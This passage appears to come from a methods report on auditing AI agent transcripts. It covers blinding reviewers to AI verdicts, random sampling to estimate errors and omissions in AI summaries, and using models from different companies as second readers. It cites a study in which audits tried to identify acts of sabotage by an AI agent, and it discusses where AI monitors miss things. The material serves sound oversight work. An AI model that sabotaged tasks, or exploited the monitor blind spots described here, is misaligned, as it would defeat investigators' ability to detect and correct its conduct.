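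Hiding every verdict would lose some of the time the AI saves, because its explanation often points the reviewer to the important step. A team could instead hide the verdicts for a random share of transcripts and compare how often reviewers disagree with the AI. If they disagreed on 15% of transcripts with the verdict hidden but only 4% with it visible, seeing the verdict would account for most of the gap, provided the samples were large enough. About 110 transcripts in each group would give an 80% chance of detecting a gap of that size. Some of the gap may be a benefit, because the AI's explanation can correct a reviewer's mistake. A third person would have to reread some of the disputed transcripts to find out.

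Summaries need a different check, because a reviewer can't judge a summary without the original. Two kinds of random sample catch different errors. In the first, a person picks statements at random from the AI's reports and traces each one to the transcript. If eight of 100 statements are wrong, the error rate is probably between 4% and 15%. Checking 100 statements at 15 minutes each would take 25 hours, which is feasible for a large investigation. But this check can't find what the reports left out.

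To find omissions, a person has to read some randomly chosen raw transcripts and write down the main events before opening the AI's summary. If the AI omits something important from one summary in 20, reading 59 transcripts gives about a 95% chance of seeing at least one omission, provided the reader notices everything important. When transcripts are too long for this to be practical, the reader could take random passages instead, as METR did, and check whether the summary mentions the important events in them. A passage may be hard to understand on its own, so the reader should be able to look at what came before it.

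Using different models reduces the risk that one model's tendencies determine the whole result. METR had no access to the main model in the Hugging Face incident and relied on Sol, which had taken part. When possible, at least one reader should be a different model from the agent it reads about, ideally from another company. Shenoy and colleagues provide some evidence that second opinions help. Combining the results of two auditing procedures raised Claude Fable 5.1's score for identifying acts of sabotage from 37% to 46%, and combining two human audits raised the average score from 22% to 34%. Partly correct answers received half credit. Both combined scores assume that someone can pick the correct diagnosis out of several wrong ones, which the people in the study were not good at.

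Different models may still share blind spots, since companies train them on similar text and in similar ways. Their disagreements also create work. If two models each wrongly flag 5% of harmless transcripts, independently of each other, they will disagree on 9.5% of them. In a collection of 10,000 harmless transcripts, that is 950 disagreements, which would take more than 400 hours to read at 27 minutes each. For a large collection, it is more practical to have the second model reread everything the first one flagged and a random sample of what it cleared. People can then concentrate on the disagreements and read a few transcripts that both models cleared.
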